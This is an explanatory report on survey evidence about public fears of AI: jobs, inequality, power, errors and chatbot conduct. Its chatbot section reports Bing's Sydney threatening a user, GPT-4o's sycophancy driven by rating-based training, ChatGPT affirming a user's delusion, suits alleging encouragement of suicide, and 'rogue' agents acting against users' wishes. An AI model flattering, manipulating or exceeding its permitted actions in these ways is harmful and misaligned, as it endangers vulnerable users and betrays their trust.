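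AI's effect on employment by 2026 is less clear than the effect people expect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs in American payroll records. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The French study also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending and that total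 employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The American researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap they found, which shrinks when they account for education. If AI is the cause, though, most of the harm so far has fallen on young people who were never hired, and a survey that asks workers about their own jobs will miss many of them.

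### What work is like

People can also keep their jobs but find them worse. A translator may now correct machine drafts instead of writing translations, and a warehouse worker may have to follow a pace set by software that also counts pauses. They may feel that their skill no longer matters, or that nobody treats them as capable of judgement. Few surveys cover this.

The King's survey asked whether AI would make today's young people better or worse off than their parents' generation in several respects. On having fulfilling and meaningful work, 42% of the public said worse off and 16% said better off. On finding and keeping a job, 45% said worse off. Respondents were judging a generation's prospects, so their answers don't show how they feel about their own work.

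Among workers, 35% were excited that AI might make their own job easier or more interesting, and 55% were not. The survey also asked what they would do if AI took over the routine parts of their job, and offered answers such as learning new skills and doing more meaningful tasks. Among workers without a higher education, 35% expected none of these benefits, twice the share among graduates. Perhaps they think their job consists mostly of routine work.

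Anthropic's survey, which is more indirect evidence, asked how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks and how much AI respondents wanted in their own job. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for research and data analysis, which were among the tasks where they rated AI most highly. People did accept AI more readily for tasks they thought it did well, but doubts about accuracy can't be the whole reason they refused it. Some may fear that it would replace them, and others may like doing the work. To find out, a pollster would have to ask them why they refused.

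### Who gets the money

Even if everyone kept a good job, people might object to how the gains from AI were divided. In the King's survey, 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% thought society would share the benefits fairly, and 6% thought they would go mainly to workers who became more productive. A smaller majority of employers, 58%, also expected investors and large companies to gain most.

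This fear doesn't always go with fear for one's job. YouGov (2026) found that young American adults were more likely than older ones to believe that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. A person can hold both views, for instance by expecting AI to make medicine cheap for everyone but leave them without a career in graphic design.

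Worry about inequality is also more partisan than worry about job losses. In the ABC News poll, majorities in every party saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of it increasing economic inequality. The Clearer Thinking survey found a similar pattern. A campaign against job losses could therefore attract support from both parties, but might lose much of that support if it also demanded redistribution of wealth.

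Some survey questions make the fear of unequal gains hard to isolate because they combine it with other fears. The King's survey asked whether AI would lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society", and 51% of the public agreed. Someone who expects more inequality but not more polarisation has no good way to answer that question.

### Who has the power

Fears about power concern who gets to make decisions for everyone else. Suppose one company ran the AI that most hospitals, schools and newspapers relied on, and hired so many people that unemployment fell. Fears about jobs would ease, but the company would have enormous power. Or suppose a government owned all the AI and paid every citizen the same generous income from it. That government would still be very hard to vote out if it used its AI against opponents.

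Jobs and power are connected, because workers who are easy to replace have little to bargain with. A pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation found that young Americans in focus groups worried that AI was shifting power and control from workers to companies and employers. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities said that AI companies encourage the use of AI because they want more power for themselves and because they want to replace human workers.

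Polls on corporate power usually ask about technology companies in general. In a June 2026 Fox News poll, 52% of voters thought Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% thought big government was the greater threat. In 2019, 35% had chosen Big Tech and 58% big government. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans agreed with the statement in its title. The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 technology companies and has a clear interest in that answer, commissioned the survey. Neither result shows how much of the resentment is due to AI, since people also complain about social media, online shopping and app stores. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports more specifically that people think AI companies and their leaders have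 too much influence on lawmakers.

People answering the Fox question also had to choose between company power and government power, although many may fear both. In Anthropic's survey, surveillance was among the most common worries, and only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, hardly more than trusted AI companies. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. Still, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. These answers are consistent if people want someone to restrain the companies but would rather the government didn't do it alone. In the Clearer Thinking survey, authoritarian control ranked above job losses and concentrated power, so a pollster who asks only about companies may miss the larger fear.

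Britons are more likely than Americans to expect AI to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable. In Britain, 52% of the public told King's that it would, and 22% disagreed. In an American poll from January 2026 that King's quotes for comparison, 36% agreed and 50% disagreed. This difference is harder to explain, because Americans don't seem to trust AI companies much more. They may think corporate decisions are already so opaque that AI can't make them much worse.

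### Which policies answer these fears

Labour policy can help people who lose a job or whose job gets worse, through measures such as retraining, unemployment insurance, notice before redundancies, and union agreements on how employers use AI. These measures are popular. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which summarises the same British survey, reports that 53% supported government-guaranteed retraining for workers displaced by AI. In the United States, Kornbluh and Rodney's *Milken-Harris Poll* (2026) reports that 80% wanted AI workforce programmes.

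But retraining only works if there are other jobs to train for. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that there were other jobs during earlier technological revolutions, but that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. If AI did cause lasting mass unemployment, a laid-off accountant who retrained as a bookkeeper would soon be laid off again, and governments would need another way to provide people with an income.

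Taxes could pay for that income and spread the gains. In the King's survey, 53% backed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining, though 43% of employers opposed it. Such a tax might also slow replacement by making it more expensive. It would be hard to administer, because a company can replace people gradually by not hiring, as the French and American data suggest many do, and then deny having replaced anyone.

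Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, describes a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults on forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. This is the central idea of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. Stanciuc also lists objections, including property rights, discouraged investment and the possibility that the survey's wording raised support.

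The fund would spread the gains more widely, but it might not replace many wages. If AI companies paid out $100 billion a year in dividends, half of that would be about $190 a year for each American adult. The payments would have to be many times larger for a laid-off worker to live on them. The fund's effect on power would depend on who voted its shares. If the government did, it would gain influence over the companies, which would reassure people who fear Big Tech but alarm those who fear the state.

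Competition policy targets concentrated power more directly. Authorities can block mergers, break up dominant companies or stop them from shutting out rivals. These measures would do little to protect jobs, though. Products from ten competing AI companies could replace as many workers as a monopoly's products, and perhaps more, because competition would lower prices.

Safety testing doesn't directly address any of these fears, because a model can pass every test and still replace a translator. One of Anthropic's policy frameworks would require independent safety testing of frontier models and let governments block or recall dangerous ones, while a separate framework deals with job displacement. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government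 to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

Testing could even make the threat to jobs worse. In the King's survey, employers' most common reason for not using AI more widely was concern about risks such as errors and bias, which 36% mentioned. A convincing test that ruled out these faults would remove employers' most common reason for not giving AI more of the work.

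## What do people fear about AI being wrong?

The errors and bias that make some employers hesitate to use AI also worry the public. Pollsters often call this worry "misinformation", but that word covers forged videos and propaganda as well as mistakes. A chatbot malfunctions when it invents a court case, but a program that makes a convincing fake video of a senator is doing what its user wants, and a better program would make the video more convincing.

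### Four meanings of "misinformation" and "error"

People who say they worry about AI misinformation or AI errors may have any of four things in mind:

| Meaning | Example | Would a better system help? |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that nobody intended | A chatbot invents a law about garden fences | Yes |
| Biased decisions about people | A hiring program marks down women | Only if "better" includes fair treatment |
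| Deliberate deception | Someone fakes a video of a politician | No, the fake would be more convincing |
| Failure where the stakes are high | Software misses a tumour on a scan | Yes, but even rare errors may be too many |

Hallucinations, as developers call unintended false answers, are clearly a reliability problem, but bias is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on the past decisions of managers who favoured men. The program could discriminate precisely because it predicts those decisions almost perfectly. A rejected applicant who depended on a fair judgement has a reliability worry, but an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the fault unless the testers also checked whether equally qualified men and women got the same result.

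Most high-stakes failures are false answers or biased decisions in settings where they do more damage. A model that gets one answer in a hundred wrong is good enough for a pub quiz but dangerous for questions about drug doses. Deepfakes are not a reliability problem, although they can cause one if a chatbot later repeats the forgery as fact.

### What the polls measure

Verasight found that 86% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about "Misinformation in AI output" when it asked "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" Respondents could have had either a chatbot's mistake or a fake video in mind, since both are AI output. They could choose extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, or say they were unfamiliar with the topic. Anyone who was only slightly concerned had to pick "somewhat" or "not at all", which probably raised the total. Verasight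 published the figure in May 2026 but surveyed the 1,519 respondents in September 2025.

The finding that 81% were concerned about bias in AI training and output is just as hard to interpret, because "bias" can mean discrimination or a political slant. The Clearer Thinking survey covered the two separately, and conservatives and progressives differed in their concern about discrimination but not about political slant.

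Other pollsters use "misinformation" mainly for deception. The polling centre AP-NORC asks about AI's role in spreading misinformation, and its *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that concern about this was still high. Only 37% of Americans in that poll thought it was easy to know whether information is true. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., gives the Clearer Thinking survey's full description of misinformation, which covers a hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant and Russian bots that impersonated Americans. None of the survey's 16 concerns was about a chatbot's unintended mistakes, so the survey can't show that people fear deepfakes more than false answers.

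People who use AI regularly seem to bring up mistakes more often than deception. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its own users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. Claude then sorted the answers, and each person could count towards several concerns:

| Concern | Share of those interviewed |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as false answers and invented citations | 26.7% |
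| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Misinformation, such as deepfakes and propaganda | 13.6% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% |

These people had already chosen to use one company's product and were talking to it when they answered, so the shares don't describe the public. The 13.6% therefore can't be compared with the 52% who worried about misinformation in the Anthropic Public Record. The sorting also seems to have mixed mistakes with deception. The remark Anthropic chose to illustrate misinformation begins "An assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong", which is a complaint about unreliability.

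*Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (2025) surveyed about 500 journalists, who could choose up to two dangers from a list that separated inaccurate content, biased data and criminal uses. Some 11.6% chose both inaccurate content and biased data, while 4% chose both inaccurate content and criminal uses. Journalists may see inaccuracy and bias as related faults, or fewer of them may have chosen criminal uses overall.

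### Which failures people notice

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave people concrete situations instead of using the word "misinformation". In August 2025 they asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso, and randomly assigned each person one of 24 scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. Half the participants read only about a task, such as getting legal advice on a property line, and said what could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong, for instance that Waso cited a law that didn't exist.

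When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27% of their answers mentioned hallucination and 28% mentioned output that was poor in some other way, such as being too wordy. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. People seem to think of faults that are visible on the screen. The researchers point out that malicious use may also have come up rarely because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and people may not readily imagine themselves acting maliciously.

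The harm people expected depended more on the task than on the type of error. In one scenario, Waso failed to name any African country beginning with K, and participants mentioned false beliefs and loss of trust. In another, it suggested a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy, and they mentioned bodily injury. The researchers classed both errors as failures of common sense. A poll that asks about "errors" in general therefore leaves respondents to imagine the stakes, and their answers may vary greatly depending on whether they think of trivia or an allergic friend.

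Not everyone expected errors. When participants explained their opinion of what generative AI can do, 55% of the answers were entirely positive, and one person called AI "non biased and fact based". But an unusually high share of participants, about 93%, already used generative AI, partly because the recruitment notice mentioned it, so Li and colleagues don't treat the results as representative of the country.

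Participants also said in their own words who should deal with the harms: about 49% named government or regulators, 47% AI companies, 12% users and 7% the general public. Nearly 30% wanted several of these to share the work. They tended to hold companies and governments responsible for guardrails and data collection, and users for checking what the chatbot told them. This division is sensible if users have some way to check, but a patient, for example, usually can't check a diagnosis.

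### How often leading models are wrong

One current measure is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of hard factual questions from fields including health, law and business. The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

In December 2026 the highest scorer was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. So it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partially answered the remaining 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

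Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were much more cautious. They gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, so they were wrong on at most 4% of all the questions. But their net scores were no higher than 64, so they got at most about two thirds right. A lawyer who checks every citation might prefer the model that knows more, while a patient who can't check would be safer with the one that declines more often.

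Developers have to make the same choice. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. The company also found what it called a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Confident errors are harder for users to catch than hesitant ones.

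Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the real improvement is larger than the rise from about zero to 67.

Public opinion may lag behind these changes. Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey in which Americans rated the accuracy of chatbots at 6.35 out of 10 on average. AI Directory describes a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 51% used AI for research but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. That much distrust would be excessive for simple questions put to the best models, but it is more reasonable for hard questions, particularly as many people use cheaper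 or older models. The test doesn't measure bias or deepfakes, so a falling error rate is no reason to worry less about either.

### Fearing both that AI fails and that it works

People who say both that AI can't be trusted and that it will take their job may seem to contradict themselves, because employers should still need their staff if AI is unreliable.

Many people do hold both worries. In Verasight's sample, 86% were concerned about misinformation and 82% about job loss. At most 32% (14% plus 18%) were therefore unconcerned about one or the other, so at least 68% were concerned about both. By the same calculation, at least 63% were concerned about both bias and job loss. On inaccuracy specifically, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* placed nearly three quarters of Americans in the two groups whose members were typically very or extremely concerned about both inaccurate information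 and job loss.

Employers can profit from replacing people with a system that makes more mistakes. Suppose a company answers 100,000 customer questions a year. Its staff cost $5 per question and get 2% wrong, while a chatbot costs 50 cents and gets 6% wrong. Switching saves $450,000 and produces 4,000 more wrong answers. If each wrong answer does $200 of damage, but customers bear $150 of it and the company only $50, the extra mistakes cost the company $200,000. It still gains $250,000. The staff lose their jobs to a less accurate system, and customers bear $600,000 of the added damage.

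AI may also do one job well and another badly. In the Anthropic Public Record, 44% of Americans said AI was at least as good as people at service and support, far fewer than said the same about research. A market researcher can reasonably fear that AI will replace them and still not want to deal with AI when their bank blocks their card.

The two worries can also be about different times. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, 37% mentioned unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, and most of them (29% of all interviewees) had seen this happen. Only 18% mentioned economic displacement, and most of them (14% of all interviewees) expected it rather than having seen it. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts this year can still think a later version will do their job. The two views conflict only if a person believes both that AI will stay too unreliable for any employer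 to use in their line of work and that employers will use it there anyway.

### Which policies fit which errors

Accuracy tests can find unintended false answers, as long as they use the kinds of questions the system will face. A good average score across law, health and business doesn't show that a model can read scans. To find bias, testers must also compare results between groups of people. In Verasight's *How AI use is spreading while trust trails*, 79% of respondents favoured safety testing for AI models. But a legislator can't tell from this what to test for, since a law that required tests only for help with weapons would also count as safety testing. Only 28% were at least somewhat confident that regulators could enforce such rules and keep pace with new technologies.

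According to Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, 71% of respondents wanted clear labels on content that AI has generated or heavily modified. Labels could help people recognise a deepfake, but someone making one to deceive voters has good reason to leave the label off. Labels also do little about a chatbot's false answers, because its users already know they are talking to AI. Those users would learn more from other disclosures, such as published error rates for their task or a notice that the system is unsure of a particular answer.

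Human review can catch errors before they do harm, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. But review works only if reviewers check the output. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. More accurate models could make this worse. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth document will probably keep reading closely, but one who finds a mistake in every thousandth may stop. Employers would have to give reviewers enough time, and could insert known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

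If the company in the example were liable for the full $200 for each wrong answer, the 4,000 extra mistakes would cost it $800,000, more than the $450,000 it saves, and it would do better to keep its staff. Liability can therefore protect customers, and also workers for as long as the chatbot is less accurate than they are. When Anthropic asked Americans to pick the three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% included holding AI companies legally liable for harm, more than chose any other option. But the company that uses a model carelessly is often not the one that built it, so the law has to specify how they share the cost. Liability is a weaker remedy for deepfakes, because victims may never find out who made them.

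Appeal rights are most useful against biased or mistaken decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan. The applicant has to know that a program was involved and why the loan was refused, and the person who hears the appeal needs the power to reverse the decision. Even then, an applicant can't see how the program treated everyone else, so a regulator or court would need the records of many decisions to find out whether it turns down women more often than equally qualified men.

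## What do people fear about how chatbots behave in conversation?

Chatbot conversation first became a public worry because of behaviour that accuracy tests would not have caught. In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions, and it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose wrote afterwards that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems. He worried instead that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might one day do dangerous things themselves.

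Roose feared what chatbots do to their users and was also uneasy that the machine seemed to have a will of its own. As companion chatbots spread, people also began to worry that these chatbots would replace human relationships. A product can justify one of these worries without the others. For example, a chatbot might be kind and obedient company for a widower and still lead him to stop calling his friends.

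### From Sydney to the courts

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the conversation so far. Roose had asked Bing about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide, and each dark answer became part of the text the model was continuing. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model, and within days it limited conversations to five turns. Companies that sell companionship can't easily do the same, because their customers want long conversations.

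Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer talked for months to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had drawn a child into sexual and emotional conversations and failed to act when he wrote about suicide. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the case go ahead.

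According to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Garcia's suit was among those settled before trial, so it produced no final ruling on whether a chatbot's words count as speech. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

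Flattery became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it praised almost anything they typed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and people tend to rate answers highly when they agree with them. Developers call this fault sycophancy. It does little damage when a chatbot praises a bad poem, but it is dangerous when the chatbot agrees with a user who writes that the neighbours are spying on them.

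Chatbots have drawn some users into delusions. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Brooks repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't. He gave up the belief after a rival company's chatbot told him it was almost certainly false. That November, he and six other plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI. They claimed that the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

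The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also argued OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where Bing had also gone wrong.

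In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing). The referrals don't rule out harm, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still write other messages that make a suicidal teenager worse. Causation is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

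OpenAI would find it harder to make that argument about Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father blames philosophical conversations in which, he says, ChatGPT convinced Mathias that life was suffering. He told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone. If this account is right, a filter for talk of self-harm might have flagged nothing for much of the time.

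### Where the cases stood in December 2026

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that one court handle the Californian cases against OpenAI together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. By the start of December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

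The cases also cover harm to people who never used the chatbot. Edelson (2026), the Raines' law firm, describes one of its suits as the first to tie an AI chatbot to a homicide. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid belief that she was a threat. Daily Journal reports that a federal judge has refused to halt a related lawsuit while the state case continues (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

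State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026, Florida in June and eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states complain of suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents.

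The states' main legal claim gives them a reason to group these harms, even if doing so looks like conflation. They accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when they weren't, and any of the harms could help prove that. Conflation would become a problem if the states won and had to say what OpenAI should change. Less flattery might have helped Soelberg, but it wouldn't correct a tax calculation or keep an agent out of somebody else's computer.

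### How common serious harm is

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots seriously harm people, partly because many of those harmed will never sue. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, counted at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. The number of suits has since grown, but part of the growth may come from lawyers looking for clients. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many firms now advertise for people with such claims.

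In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Most of these ChatGPT users may have been in trouble anyway. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones. The figures therefore can't show whether ChatGPT does more harm or good. If it made matters worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million and persuaded one in a hundred to get help, it would harm 1,200 people a week and benefit 12,000. The harm would still be a scandal even though more people benefited, and those who benefited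 would never appear in a court record. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare what happens over time to similar people who do and don't confide in chatbots.

The public has little evidence except individual stories. In focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, participants repeatedly cited the deaths of Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that could happen. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so two widely reported deaths can make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. But a parent can reasonably worry about an unlikely harm, just as people fence swimming pools although very few children drown in any one of them.

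Both boys were minors, and politicians mostly discuss this worry as one about children. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone argues that adults are just as vulnerable to flattery and persuasion. The cases partly support her, since most of the people in Frances and Pierre's count were adults. Some campaigners want to ban companion chatbots for children, but such a ban would not have helped Brooks or Soelberg.

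### Losing relationships

Someone can worry that chatbots will replace human relationships without believing that they drive anyone to suicide. The main survey on this comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment.

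A three-point gap among some 10,000 respondents is probably more than chance, but different wording could easily reverse it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and two thirds feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions. Relationships with AI ranked far below job losses in the Clearer Thinking survey. But that survey described bonds with AI companions, while Seismic asked about losing something. A person may not mind a stranger having an AI girlfriend and still dread a society in which people no longer try to make friends.

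Seismic also found that 52% of parents would be worried if their child formed a friendship with an AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic staff helped to write, puts the share who would worry about a romance at 69%, while the foundation's press release puts it at 67%. Parents answered before the Raine lawsuit but eight months after Garcia's, so some will have known about Setzer. But the question was hypothetical, and a parent could say that a child's romance with a chatbot would worry them without having given the possibility much thought.

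It is hard to say how many teenagers have such romances. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) describes a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, in which nearly one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. The share who had had one themselves could be much lower. If only one student in 100 had, and each student knew about the love lives of 20 others chosen at random, about 19% would truthfully answer yes. The survey also found that 42% of students had used AI for companionship or knew someone who had.

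The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that 15% of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, which draws on the same research, found that these people tended to have worse relationships with their human partners. That fits the fear that chatbots damage relationships, but people in unhappy relationships may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot for comfort.

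People who use AI a lot share the worry. Among Americans who use it daily, 53% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 12% thought it would make them better, according to Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans*. Yet in a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies, almost half of young adults expected AI romance to improve human happiness over the next decade by giving emotional support, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over (Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026)). These views are compatible, because a lonely person may be happier with an AI partner than with nobody and also less likely to go out and meet someone.

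When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some of these users missed the warmth that other people were calling dangerous flattery. A company that makes its chatbot colder to protect vulnerable users will disappoint customers who liked it as it was, and may lose them to a competitor.

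Polls about children and AI often mix fears about companionship with other fears. In a European poll by Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that campaigns on children's use of media, at least 84% of parents were concerned about each risk they were asked about, compared with 56% to 72% of teenagers. The leading concerns included inaccurate information, impersonation and misuse of data, which have little to do with a child falling in love with a chatbot, so a legislator couldn't fairly quote the 84% in support of limits on companion chatbots.

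### Losing the ability to think

In the Anthropic Public Record, only job loss worried more Americans than people becoming unable to think for themselves. Many teenagers share this fear. In Common Sense Media's poll, 54% worried about becoming too dependent on AI, and 62% said it would reduce creativity.

The fear that people will lose skills by relying on chatbots falls between the fear of harm to the user and the fear of losing relationships. Like the harms in the lawsuits, it is about what talking with a chatbot does to a person, but it applies even when everything the chatbot writes is harmless and correct. A student who asks for help with every essay may get excellent advice each time and never learn to plan one alone. This makes the fear closer to the worry about friendship, since both are about losing an ability by not practising it.

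Companies can train a model to stop agreeing with delusions, but they can't make students less tempted to give it their homework without making it less useful. Some could offer a mode in which the model responds with questions instead of answers, though a student in a hurry can switch it off. Schools and parents would have to do much of the work of preventing overreliance. A gradual decline in someone's ability to think is also less likely than a death to lead to a lawsuit, because nobody can identify when it began.

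### A will of its own

Sydney's declaration of love was disturbing even though it harmed nobody, because it read as if it came from someone who wanted something. This unease is different from the fear that AI will take over, since a person can find a chatbot creepy and still be sure that it can only write. In the German survey of AI anxiety, fear of humanlike machines and fear that AI will sideline people or escape human control were separate factors.

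A chatbot that seems to have feelings may frighten some people but attract and comfort others, and those it comforts may be in more danger. Setzer became attached to a character that wrote as if it loved him, and some people who were drawn into delusions came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious. Whether behaviour like Sydney's is also evidence that future systems could escape control depends on what causes the behaviour, not on how it feels to the reader.

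Pollsters have asked much less about this unease than about jobs or misinformation. The states' complaints about rogue agents are a more practical version of it. An agent that breaks into a computer without permission does damage whether or not it has a will, and investigators can establish what it did without settling that question.

### Whether human-like language causes the fear

Critics of the way people write about AI often blame words such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates". They argue that this anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to machines, makes readers overestimate AI and fear the wrong things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this at New York University and Boston University between January and May 2026. They recruited Americans online, asked for their views on AI, gave them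 seven or eight pages to read, and then asked again. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 participants in five groups:

| What people read about | Participants | Sample of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, in human terms | 175 | "how they think and make the decisions they do" |
| Language models, in neutral terms | 162 | "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems, in human terms | 191 | "smart engines" |
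| Recommendation systems, in neutral terms | 190 | "complex sets of algorithms" |
| Severe dangers of AI | 97 | "the immense power of nuclear weapons" |

Recommendation systems are programs that choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube or Amazon. The two versions about each technology had the same content, so a difference between their readers would come from the language.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes. Three were about whether the user, the company or the AI itself is most responsible when something goes wrong. Others covered whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other people, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

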